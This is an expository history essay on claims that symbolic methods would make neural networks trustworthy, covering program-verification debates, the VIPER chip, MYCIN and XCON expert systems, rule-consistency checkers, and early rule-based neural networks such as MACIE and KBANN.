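# The history of claims that symbolic methods would make neural networks trustworthy

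## What a guarantee covers, and what proofs of ordinary software achieved

Symbolic methods in artificial intelligence (AI) work on explicit statements that people can write and read, such as if-then rules, logical formulas and computer programs. A neural network, or connectionist system, passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on the weights between those units, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a body of data. A person who reads the weights learns very little about what the network will do with an unfamiliar input. A hybrid or neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with a symbolic method.

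Since the late 1980s, researchers, companies and public agencies have claimed in various forms that a symbolic part would make neural networks trustworthy. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a bank. He wants money that leaves one account to always arrive in another, even if the bank's software includes a neural network. A network that is right nearly every time could still lose a transfer. But Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in the same article that he did not believe in a separate mechanism for symbols.

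Researchers have attached the symbolic part in six places, and what it can promise depends a good deal on which:

- Rules written into a network: a doctor's diagnostic rule sets the starting weights, and training then adjusts them.
- Rules read out of a network: a program queries a trained credit-scoring network and writes if-then rules that mostly give the same answers.
- A monitor around a network: a short conventional program takes the controls from a neural autopilot once the aircraft strays too far from the runway's centre line.
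- A proof about a network: a theorem that no change to a photograph below a certain size alters the label the network gives it.
- A logic program above a network: the network reads two handwritten digits and the logic program adds them.
- A checker on a network's outputs: a language model writes a mathematical proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts it only if every step follows.

### The form of a guarantee

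The strongest thing anyone has promised from these arrangements is a guarantee, which is a proved statement with a particular form. It needs a mathematical model M of the system, a list of assumptions E about the world in which the system runs, and a specification S, meaning a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The guarantee is then:

for every behaviour b of M, if E holds of b, then S holds of b.

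Formal verification means proving such statements. It differs from testing because a proof covers every behaviour, while a tester tries some and hopes that the rest are similar. Usually a program checks the proof, and that program is sound if it never accepts a false statement.

The formula refers to neither a physical machine nor what anybody wanted. Suppose a lift's engineers want to keep people from falling down the shaft. They take S to be "the car never moves while any door is open", model the controller and the doors, assume a steady power supply, and prove the conditional. People can still get hurt in four ways.

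1. S is not what people wanted. A door on the fifth floor opens onto an empty shaft while the car stands still on the second. The car has not moved, so S holds, and somebody falls. The difference between the specification and what people wanted is the specification gap.
2. M, or one of its symbols, does not match the world. The model contains a symbol, "doors closed", which in the building is a switch on the door frame, and somebody has taped the switch down. A power surge does similar damage, because it makes E false and the theorem then promises nothing.
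3. The checker or the running code differs from what the engineers proved. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, mistranslates a line. Or a technician installs last year's version, or a bug in the checker let a broken proof through.
4. The proof covers only part of the system. The engineers modelled normal running and left out the maintenance mode, in which the car can move with its doors open.

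In all four cases the theorem may be true, and it can even be true but empty. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, points out that if S is logically equivalent to "true", one can prove in a single step that any program meets it. The theorem is also empty if no real situation satisfies E.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, drew up a similar list for ordinary programs in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He counted five ways for a verified program to go wrong: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler may be wrong, the program that checks the proof may be wrong, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. He was not very worried about the proof checker, because it is a single program that everybody uses and so can be worth a great deal of human scrutiny.

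McCarthy also distinguished two kinds of specification that people tend to confuse. For a program that does part of an airport control tower's job, one specification relates outputs to inputs, for example by requiring the program to clear a plane to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question about its text. The other specification is that the planes land safely, which depends on sensors, radio links, pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. Proving that the second specification is met requires a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes, and the proof is only as reliable as that theory.

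### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued over most of these points decades ago, about programs without neural networks. McCarthy (1985) restated an idea he had published in 1962, that programmers would debug proofs instead of programs, because a proof can be finished, whereas no feasible number of successful runs can show that a program is correct.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that advocates of program verification misunderstood how proofs produce belief. Mathematicians publish some 200,000 theorems a year, by an estimate they quote, and some turn out to be wrong. Other mathematicians correct the errors as they read a proof, retell it, generalise it and use it in their own work. They argued that nobody would do this for the verification of a program, because it is enormously long and dull. They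 imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line package into an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". He knows that the program is formally correct but not whether it is safe or dependable, and his new confidence may lead him to remove the redundancy that would have contained a failure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had already left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because verified programs were not supposed to have any.

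They also argued that real software is not just a larger version of a textbook algorithm. It is full of patches and special cases (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and changing one line can wreck it, so they thought a proof of a large system could not be the sum of proofs of its parts. Their other argument was that no proof can cover the step from people's informal requirements to a formal program, a problem now called the specification gap.

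Communications of the ACM printed several pages of replies that November, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, compared an unproved program to a theorem of geometry before Euclid, when people could only test it on diagrams. He argued that a few diagrams, or a few test cases, leave you with only a conjecture. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the paper quotation by quotation. He observed that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust compilers. He also argued that a proof can be split into parts, one for each subroutine and one for the main program. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but conceded that the price made no commercial sense.

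Maurer agreed about the informal step. He wrote that there are two kinds of correctness and that only one can be proved, namely whether the program meets its specification. Whether the specification is what users want is a separate question, and in practice more of the bugs usually lie there. He expected verified programs to fail by "working to rule", for example by sending out a cheque for $0.00 because the specification did not forbid it. Another correspondent, Richard Hill of the research company A. C. Nielsen, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which staff spent 48 percent of their hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Enhancements for users took up 40 percent of that time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took up only 17 percent. These figures fit Maurer's remark but are suggestive at best, because some of the enhancements must have reflected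 changes of mind rather than mistakes in the original specification.

De Millo and colleagues were not persuaded, and replied that there was no objective evidence that verification did as well as even casual testing. That was a fair complaint in 1979. They also held that verifying any system big enough for a real task was basically impossible, whatever the stakes, but people have since done it. Machine checking removed much of the need for a human reader. Lamport's later comment on his letter to Communications of the ACM seems about right. He said their paper made good observations but set sensible engineering against a version of verification that only naive people believed in, though he admitted there were quite a few such people.

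Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer reopened the debate. In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that the phrase "program verification" relies on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure whose properties can be proved, but a program running in a computer is a physical cause, and its effects can be known only through experience. He concluded that a program's performance could not be completely guaranteed, even in theory.

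Ten researchers, among them Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, wrote to Communications of the ACM that Fetzer's article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and attacked a goal that nobody in the field held. In the exchange, published as *Editorial Process Verification*, Fetzer compared his critics to religious zealots. The editor, Peter Denning, pointed out that four computer scientists had reviewed the paper and that it had gone through four rounds of revision. Fetzer also stated his position more modestly than he had in his abstract, saying that verification cannot guarantee performance, so people should not pursue it in the belief that it can.

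In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the fairest account of the affair, the logician Jon Barwise cited a famous sentence in which C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, claimed that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to say that the popular version of the quotation had lost some words. Hoare had written of executing the program "in any given environment", which corresponds to the E of the guarantee. Barwise accepted the correction and added that "environment" was ambiguous, since it could mean a computer's actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

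That ambiguity was Barwise's main theme. He accused both camps of mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. Once they keep the two apart, Fetzer's argument applies to program proofs exactly as it applies to the rest of applied mathematics. Engineers still design bridges with stress equations, even though the equations describe idealised steel. Models of computers are unusually good because people built the computers. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, largely agrees, and says that Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who thinks verification lets us abandon testing altogether. This dismisses Fetzer a little too quickly, because McCarthy, in his 1989 reply to Fetzer, gave the goal of program verification as eliminating the testing of programs on cases.

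Barwise was more worried about a problem Fetzer had hardly touched. Proving that a program carries out an algorithm does not show that the algorithm is right for the job, which depends on the program's surroundings and users. A model might have to include what a user believes about the program and how fast she can work a mouse. Barwise thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. He said many of the bugs in released programs were situations the designers had failed to anticipate, and he expected this problem to be worst in applications such as air traffic control. Brian Cantwell Smith, whose work Barwise cites, had been more pessimistic. As Ladkin recounts the argument, Smith held that we could not sleep more easily even if all critical systems were proved correct, because designers build a program in terms of a model of the problem.

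### VIPER

The argument also concerned a commercial product, the VIPER microprocessor. W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of the British Ministry of Defence, for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. They kept it simple so that people could reason about it, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts. It stopped if it detected an internal error.

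The designers described the chip at several levels, each more concrete than the last. The top level was a function giving the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers. The "major state" level below it split each instruction into a sequence of events. The "block model" then showed units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, partly in logic and partly as a diagram. The lowest level was the circuit of logic gates. A full proof would show that each level does what the level above it requires. Cullyer and Pygott wrote in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (1987) that mathematical methods had proved the gate-level designs to conform to the top-level specification. Promotional material went further and offered buyers "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

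Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge had done the formal proofs using a theorem-proving system called HOL. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she explained what they covered. The proof linking the major state level to the top level was complete, but it did not show very much, because the same unexamined expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels and so no arithmetic was verified. For the block model, she had derived the effect of every instruction, in several million elementary inference steps, but had not finished comparing the results with the top level. She knew of no formal proof at the gate level, where Pygott had used an inventive kind of simulation to check the gates.

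Cohn's list of faults is more instructive than the dispute about advertising. She found minor errors in both of the upper specifications. The manufactured chips did not have these errors, but they were already in production when her work began, and the manufacturers seemed to have used different design documents from the ones she was given. Her proof therefore had little bearing on the chips. She also made a mistake of her own. When she translated the block diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines, deduced plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed only later, during an unsystematic inspection. The top-level specification did not mention resetting the chip or its time-out after a memory failure, so even a complete proof would not have covered them.

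She guessed, while calling the guess inexpert, that this abstract kind of correctness still contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems. Outside reviewers agreed with her about the gates. *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), written for NASA, found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design. Hunt was sympathetic to such work, having designed and verified a processor himself. A retrospective on the *VIPER project* describes the proof as partial and still growing, and says most of the difficulties arose in moving between notations, such as from the English description to the HOL specification.

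### Verified systems in use

Later projects did much better. The kernel of an operating system is the core program that controls what all the others may do, and seL4 is a kernel whose developers have verified all of its functions. Paulson asked one of them, Gerwin Klein, what they still test. His answer was much like the lift example. They test kernel code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, how the kernel works with the libraries and frameworks around it, and its speed and other timing properties. They also test verified code to confirm that the interface they specified is the one they intended, since testing is the only available way to check for the specification gap.

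CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source program. The proof addresses the case in which the running code differs from the code that somebody verified. Testers have found bugs in CompCert, but Paulson reports that they were in its unverified parts, and he concludes that the evidence suggests people do not discover bugs in verified code. Two systems and a colleague's account are thin evidence for a general rule, and verified code may still contain bugs that nobody has discovered. Still, this is the sort of objective evidence that the critics of 1979 said did not exist, and it supports the verifiers. De Millo and colleagues had also argued that software is so discontinuous that no proof could keep up with it. Paulson replies that this discontinuity is a problem for testing. He says a program can resemble a car that runs beautifully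 but explodes when exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it, a fault that a short drive would be unlikely to reveal, although such a drive is informative about an ordinary car.

The American defence research agency DARPA applied verification to security in its HACMS programme, whose demonstration vehicles included a quadcopter. A decade later, in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cited HACMS as proof that formally verified software can be made "meaningfully secure". He was explaining ARIA's own plans for verified software, and Kathleen Fisher, the former head of HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, so this is a sympathetic account. His claim also concerns resistance to attack, which is narrower than safety in general.

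The specification gap for compilers and kernels is about as small as it ever gets. A C program and machine code both have meanings that people can define mathematically, so experts can write down "the translation preserves the meaning" as a specification and largely agree on it. The gap is already wider for an air traffic control program, for the reasons McCarthy and Barwise gave, and a more careful proof does not narrow it.

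## Expert systems and the reliability of written rules, 1972–1995

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University tried to get reliable medical advice from a computer. Nobody can write a specification for treating meningitis as experts can for a compiler, so the group asked specialists for their rules of thumb and turned these into if-then statements. The resulting program, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and it became the best-known expert system.

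Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of MYCIN's builders, collected the project's papers in a 1984 book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as an AI program that gives expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that can take in new knowledge easily. Their first grant application, in October 1973, had promised much the same: advice for doctors, explanations of the advice on request, and a way for specialists to teach the program new rules. The builders hoped that specialists would notice mistakes because they could read the rules, and correct them one at a time, but none of this was a proved guarantee.

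### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 036 as a typical example. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (does not hold a certain dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (lives without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides, a kind of gut bacterium.

The program applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it needed. To choose a treatment it had to identify the organism, so it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity, including Rule 036. That rule required the organism's shape, so finding the shape became a new goal. MYCIN looked for rules that could determine the shape and, if they failed, asked the doctor. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

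The chain of goals also supplied the explanations. In one of van Melle's examples, MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply, which uses the answer to judge whether the organism is a contaminant. A second WHY brings up the rule that depends on that judgment, and a third brings up the rule for deciding which organisms to treat. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion.

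The 0.6 in Rule 036 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the organism is anaerobic but certain of the rest, MYCIN takes the weakest of the three conditions and multiplies, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the combined strength is

X + Y(1 − X).

The second rule adds its own value multiplied by the difference between 1 and the first rule's value. If one rule supports bacteroides at 0.6 and another at 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

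This formula quickly turns many pieces of weak evidence into near certainty. Ten rules of strength 0.2, for example, combine to give 0.89. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's builders, reports that in the early version one opposing rule could also cancel the support of many others. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, and MYCIN treated any value up to 0.2 as unknown. In about 1977 van Melle changed the formula for conflicting evidence, which raised the result in this case to 0.99.

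The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors had little effect on the treatments it recommended. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 available for positive evidence, MYCIN listed different organisms in five cases but changed its treatment in one. With only 0, 1/2 and 1, it kept the same treatment in seven. One antibiotic can kill many kinds of bacteria, so a program can name the wrong organism and still prescribe the right drug. MYCIN's success at choosing treatments is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning was sound.

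The certainty factors also made the rules harder to inspect than they looked. A rule about patients with burns gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because that organism is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Its certainty factor therefore mixed how likely the infection was with how bad it would be to miss, and a reader could not separate the two. Members of the project disagreed about whether people could change one rule at a time. In an email of February 1976, Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the program's performance. Carli Scott defended the meningitis rules, saying that Victor Yu, who wrote them, had assigned their strengths on a consistent scale and did not adjust them whenever he disliked a result.

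### The 1979 evaluation

MYCIN's builders could at least test its advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, chosen by a doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The tenth prescription was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

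The evaluators rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 percent of the time. The Stanford faculty averaged 55.5 percent, and the best of them reached 62.5. The treatments the patients actually received scored 57.5 percent, the resident 45 and the student 30. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, while the student's missed three.

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so the study shows only that the program was about as good as Stanford's specialists on these cases. Ten cases is also a very small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. I think the disagreement among the judges is at least as interesting as the scores.

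In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug and marked the program's advice unacceptable. When specialists disagree, there is no agreed specification to verify a program against. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book, MYCIN's builders wrote that they could not prove its conclusions correct "because the heuristics carry no guarantees".

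Nobody used MYCIN to treat patients. Its builders planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. They gave several reasons. The program ran only on the sort of computer that research laboratories had, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost. Doctors had to type in answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building, and found it easier to phone a specialist. Funding for the medical side ended after three years. The builders admitted they had been naive to expect that a documented need and a high-performing program would be enough.

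MYCIN's builders also declined to publish its rules, which is surprising given what they had promised. The rules left out many of the causes that connect a symptom to a conclusion, and they followed a diagnostic strategy that none of them stated. The builders had assumed that students could learn medicine from the rules, but found that they could not. MYCIN could show a doctor which rule it had used, but often could not give a reason to believe it.

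### XCON and the cost of keeping rules true

The commercial success of the period was XCON, a rule-based program for configuring computers. Digital Equipment Corporation built VAX computers to order, typically from about 90 components, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out where the parts went. Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task before McDermott developed XCON, first called R1. He writes in *The Formative Years* that Digital's manufacturing organisation had used it regularly since January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University page.

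XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it and 6,200 seven years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. Wright (1993) says the program's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid, and cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge changed annually.

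Much of this work was updating rules that had been correct when they were written. A rule about which cabinet holds a disk drive could be true until Digital redesigned the cabinet. A proof about the old rules would not have helped, because it would have applied only to the older computers. Digital found XCON useful enough to design a new rule language, RIME, and rewrite the program in it.

### Programs that checked the rules

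Rule bases of this size needed some automatic checking. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on chemotherapy. ONCOCIN's rules drew their conclusions with certainty, which made them easier to compare than MYCIN's.

The checker first sorts the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same situation, such as the dose of one drug in one course of treatment. For each group, it lists every combination of the conditions in its rules and works out which rules apply to each combination. In one example, the rules for the dose of the cancer drug cytoxan contain three conditions, which makes eight combinations.

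| Blood counts permit the full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after major radiation? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One normal rule |
| No | Yes | Yes | Redundant: two rules, same dose |
| Yes | Yes | No | Default rule only |
| No | Yes | No | Missing: no rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | One normal rule |
| No | No | Yes | Conflict: two rules, different doses |
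| Yes | No | No | Default rule only |
| No | No | No | Missing: no rule |

The conflict in the sixth row is serious. One rule reduces the dose because of the patient's blood counts, and the other does not. Redundant rules do no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, but somebody may later correct one and forget the other. With redundant rules, a system like MYCIN would count the same evidence twice.

The method worked in practice. Suwa and colleagues report in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the book version of the paper, that the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and that both engineers and doctors preferred its tables to a list of rules. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes running a similar program, CHECK, on a wide variety of rule bases.

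But the checker only compares rules with one another. Suppose the specialist types 250 milligrams when she means 150. If no other rule covers that combination of conditions, the table is still complete and consistent, but the patient gets the wrong dose. The table also has columns only for conditions that some rule already mentions, so if everybody forgot about kidney function, the checker would not detect the omission. It may also report missing rules that nobody needs, since a program that lists all combinations will include pregnant men unless someone excludes them. Suwa and colleagues therefore left it to an expert to decide which reported problems were real. MYCIN's builders also found that this kind of analysis was not enough where the reasoning relied on rules of thumb, and that the best way to test a rule base was to run cases.

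### Brittleness, and two responses to it

Testing an expert system on sample cases finds errors only in the kinds of case that somebody thinks to include. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limits. His best example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

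MYCIN also had no entry for the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which doctors understood only after the program was finished. It returned "unrecognized response" when given a name it didn't have. That is a fairly safe way to fail, because the doctor can see that something is wrong. The cholera answer is more dangerous because it looks like any other prescription. On another occasion, McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted this.

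McCarthy still thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits, since a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea. This defence relies on the human user for safety, so it does not apply to a system that acts alone.

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the essays explaining his decision, he concluded that AI could not make the software trustworthy. He argued that the rules engineers get from studying experts contradict each other, leave gaps and are often inaccurate. Engineers then add another rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones do not handle, which makes the program's behaviour hard to predict.

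This is a fair description of how people built MYCIN and XCON. Whether it is a decisive objection depends on how much the program can be tested and corrected in use. Digital had tens of thousands of orders to learn from, and a mistake might mean a missing cable. A missile shield would face its first realistic test during a nuclear attack, with no opportunity to add a rule afterwards. Parnas was right about missile defence, but his argument is much weaker for jobs in which errors do little harm and appear quickly.

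Douglas Lenat tried to remove the brittleness of expert systems by supplying the common sense they lacked. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down in a logical language from which a program could draw conclusions. He planned to have people enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading. According to VentureBeat, by 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of hand-entered items and had produced several successful applications, but it still depended on manual labour to grow, and some scientists called it a failure and a dead end. Lenat died that year, shortly after he and Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models.

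Nearly forty years of work on Cyc did not get enough common sense written down, though this does not show that the task is impossible. XCON's experience suggests that written knowledge is also hard to maintain, because much of what a useful program has to know goes out of date, unlike facts such as "people cannot be in two places at once."

### The fall of the market and what outlived it

Expert systems became a business in the early 1980s. Wyatt, of University College London, credits MYCIN's builders with encouraging this by publishing their findings and sharing EMYCIN, a version of the program without the medical rules. The boom was over by the early 1990s, and people have blamed hardware, maintenance and exaggerated promises.

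The hardware explanation is the weakest. Many companies ran expert systems on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp, and the market for these machines collapsed in about 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. This ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but cheaper computers should have helped the makers of expert systems. MYCIN's builders had named the price of suitable computers as one reason nobody used their program, and in 1984 they welcomed the arrival of smaller and cheaper ones.

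Maintenance costs probably limited the number of places where expert systems were worth having, and overselling probably made the disappointment so large. XCON is the best evidence that maintenance was expensive, but it also shows that a company will pay for it when the program saves millions. Maintenance costs do not explain why so many people had expected expert systems to be useful more widely. Exaggerated promises help explain that. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that some government agencies took MYCIN's first demonstration as a sign that programs for hospital wards would follow as soon as somebody added more infections, and that they seemed to think copying sentences out of textbooks would produce clinical expertise. In 1987, near the height of the boom, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, by Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, described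 its system as one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. The three had some reason to make their system sound rare, and XCON's owners might have disagreed, but the claim is still striking coming from practitioners.

Banks and insurers still use rule engines to process applications, usually without calling them AI, and hospital software still uses rules to warn doctors when two prescribed drugs interact. Both jobs are narrow, and somebody is paid to keep the rules up to date. MYCIN itself grew out of MEDIPHOR, a Stanford program that gave drug-interaction warnings. Certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped to devise, fared less well than rules. He and David Heckerman later wrote in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, which represent uncertain connections using ordinary probability theory, overcame many of the limitations of certainty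 factors.

### The attraction of neural networks

MYCIN's builders called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck. Getting rules out of a specialist took months of interviews, and the builders had no good way for the program to learn rules on its own. When a conclusion that depends on a chain of rules is wrong, a learning program has to work out which rules caused the error. This is the credit assignment problem, and the MYCIN group mostly left it to human experts.

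Backpropagation, a training method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, calculates how a small change in each weight of a neural network would alter the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Engineers could therefore train a network on past cases without interviewing a specialist, and retrain it when the cases changed.

The network could not answer WHY. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) still lists this among the chief weaknesses of neural networks, along with the difficulty of giving them knowledge that experts already have. Expert systems had, in principle, the opposite strengths. Developers could put in what specialists knew and print out the rules behind an answer, but the programs did not learn from experience. It was natural to expect a combination to have both sets of strengths, and in the late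 1980s researchers started to build networks out of rules.

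## Writing rules into networks and reading them out, 1987–2007

Gallant's *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems* (1987) described MACIE, one of the earliest hybrids, in which a neural network replaced an expert system's rule base. To its user, MACIE behaved much like MYCIN. It drew conclusions from the facts it had, requested missing facts that mattered, and justified its answers with if-then rules. Gallant found it amusing that the program could produce these rules, because its knowledge base contained only weights.

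In his small worked example, a network chooses between faults A, B and C using three yes-or-no readings, which count as +1 or −1. It computes a weighted sum of the readings for each fault and picks the fault with the highest sum. If only the second reading is known and it is yes, the sums are 1 for A, −3 for B and 4 for C. C leads B by 7, and the two missing readings can change that gap by at most 2, so MACIE can already rule out B. The rule "If the second reading is yes, then not B" is exactly true of this network, although nobody wrote it. MACIE then prompts for the third reading, which settles the choice between A and C.

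Gallant's larger test was an imaginary lemonade factory that made its water from hydrogen and oxygen. The factory had eight gauges, each wrong between 5 and 25 percent of the time, and the network had to identify one of eight faults or report that there was none. It was right in about 810 of every 1,000 test cases, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. It could also diagnose a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other gauges' readings were consistent with one, whereas a specialist writing rules by hand would tend to look only at the hydrogen gauges.

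Gallant wanted hydrogen faults to have more influence on the network, so he put 20 copies of that fault into the training examples. He kept frequency and importance in separate columns of a table, but training merged them in the weights. A reader could not tell the two apart there, just as in MYCIN's rule about burns.

Others were just as hopeful. *A Connectionist Expert System that Actually Works*, from 1988, used THEO as its benchmark, a forecasting program with about 700 rules that matched a skilled human forecaster. But the lemonade network had a single layer of weights. Most useful networks also have hidden units between the inputs and the outputs, and it is much harder to say what those units contribute to an answer.

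The main objection to using neural networks where mistakes are dangerous was that they could not explain their decisions. Towell and Shavlik, of the University of Wisconsin, wrote in 1991 that it is hard to be confident in the reliability of a network that cannot do so. In *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998), an Oxford thesis partly funded by Rolls-Royce, Corbett-Clark thought unexplained answers might be unacceptable in aircraft, power stations and medicine, and also in credit scoring, where a refused applicant could have a legal right to an explanation. The argument is reasonable, because an explanation gives an expert a chance to notice a mistake. But a system that explains its answers can still be wrong, as MYCIN was when it prescribed two weeks of tetracycline for cholera.

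### Rules as starting weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, put the rules in before training. Their program, KBANN, creates one unit for each conclusion in a rule base. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets −4. The unit adds up the weights of the conditions that are true, and then adds a bias of −4(P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. If the total is x, the unit's output is

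1 / (1 + e^−x).

For a unit that encodes the rule "A if B and C and not D", the weights are 4, 4 and −4, and the bias is −6. When the rule holds, the net input x is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the output is 0.88. When it fails, x is −2 or lower and the output is at most 0.12. The signal weakens somewhat along a chain of rules. If B, C and D are themselves the outputs of such units, at 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12, A is only 0.64.

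A conclusion with several rules needs a separate unit for each rule, so KBANN creates these units and adds another that switches on if any of them does. For example, Y might be proved by conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or by conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If a single unit handled both rules, each group's weights would have to reach the unit's threshold, so all seven weights would total at least twice the threshold. If the same conditions are then split into one group of 1, 3, 4 and 7 and another of 2, 5 and 6, at least one of these groups must also reach the threshold. The unit would therefore switch on for a combination that neither rule allows.

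KBANN also connects each unit to the remaining units in the layer below it, with weights close to zero, so that the network can learn to use factors the rules left out. Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights and biases.

But backpropagation adjusts the weights using only the errors in the network's final answers. Suppose A means "the undercarriage is locked down", and the rule requires the lever to be down (B), a sensor to confirm the lock (C), and no warning light to be on (D). If the lever and the sensor nearly always agree in the training data, training can raise the lever's weight to 6.5 and lower the sensor's to 2 with almost no loss of accuracy.

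| Conditions that are true | Output with the rule's weights | Output after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lever and sensor | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Lever only | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Sensor only | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Lever, sensor and warning light | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The sensor now has little effect on the unit, but the unit is still labeled "locked down". Researchers working on later hybrid systems use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a wrong meaning that still produces right answers in training.

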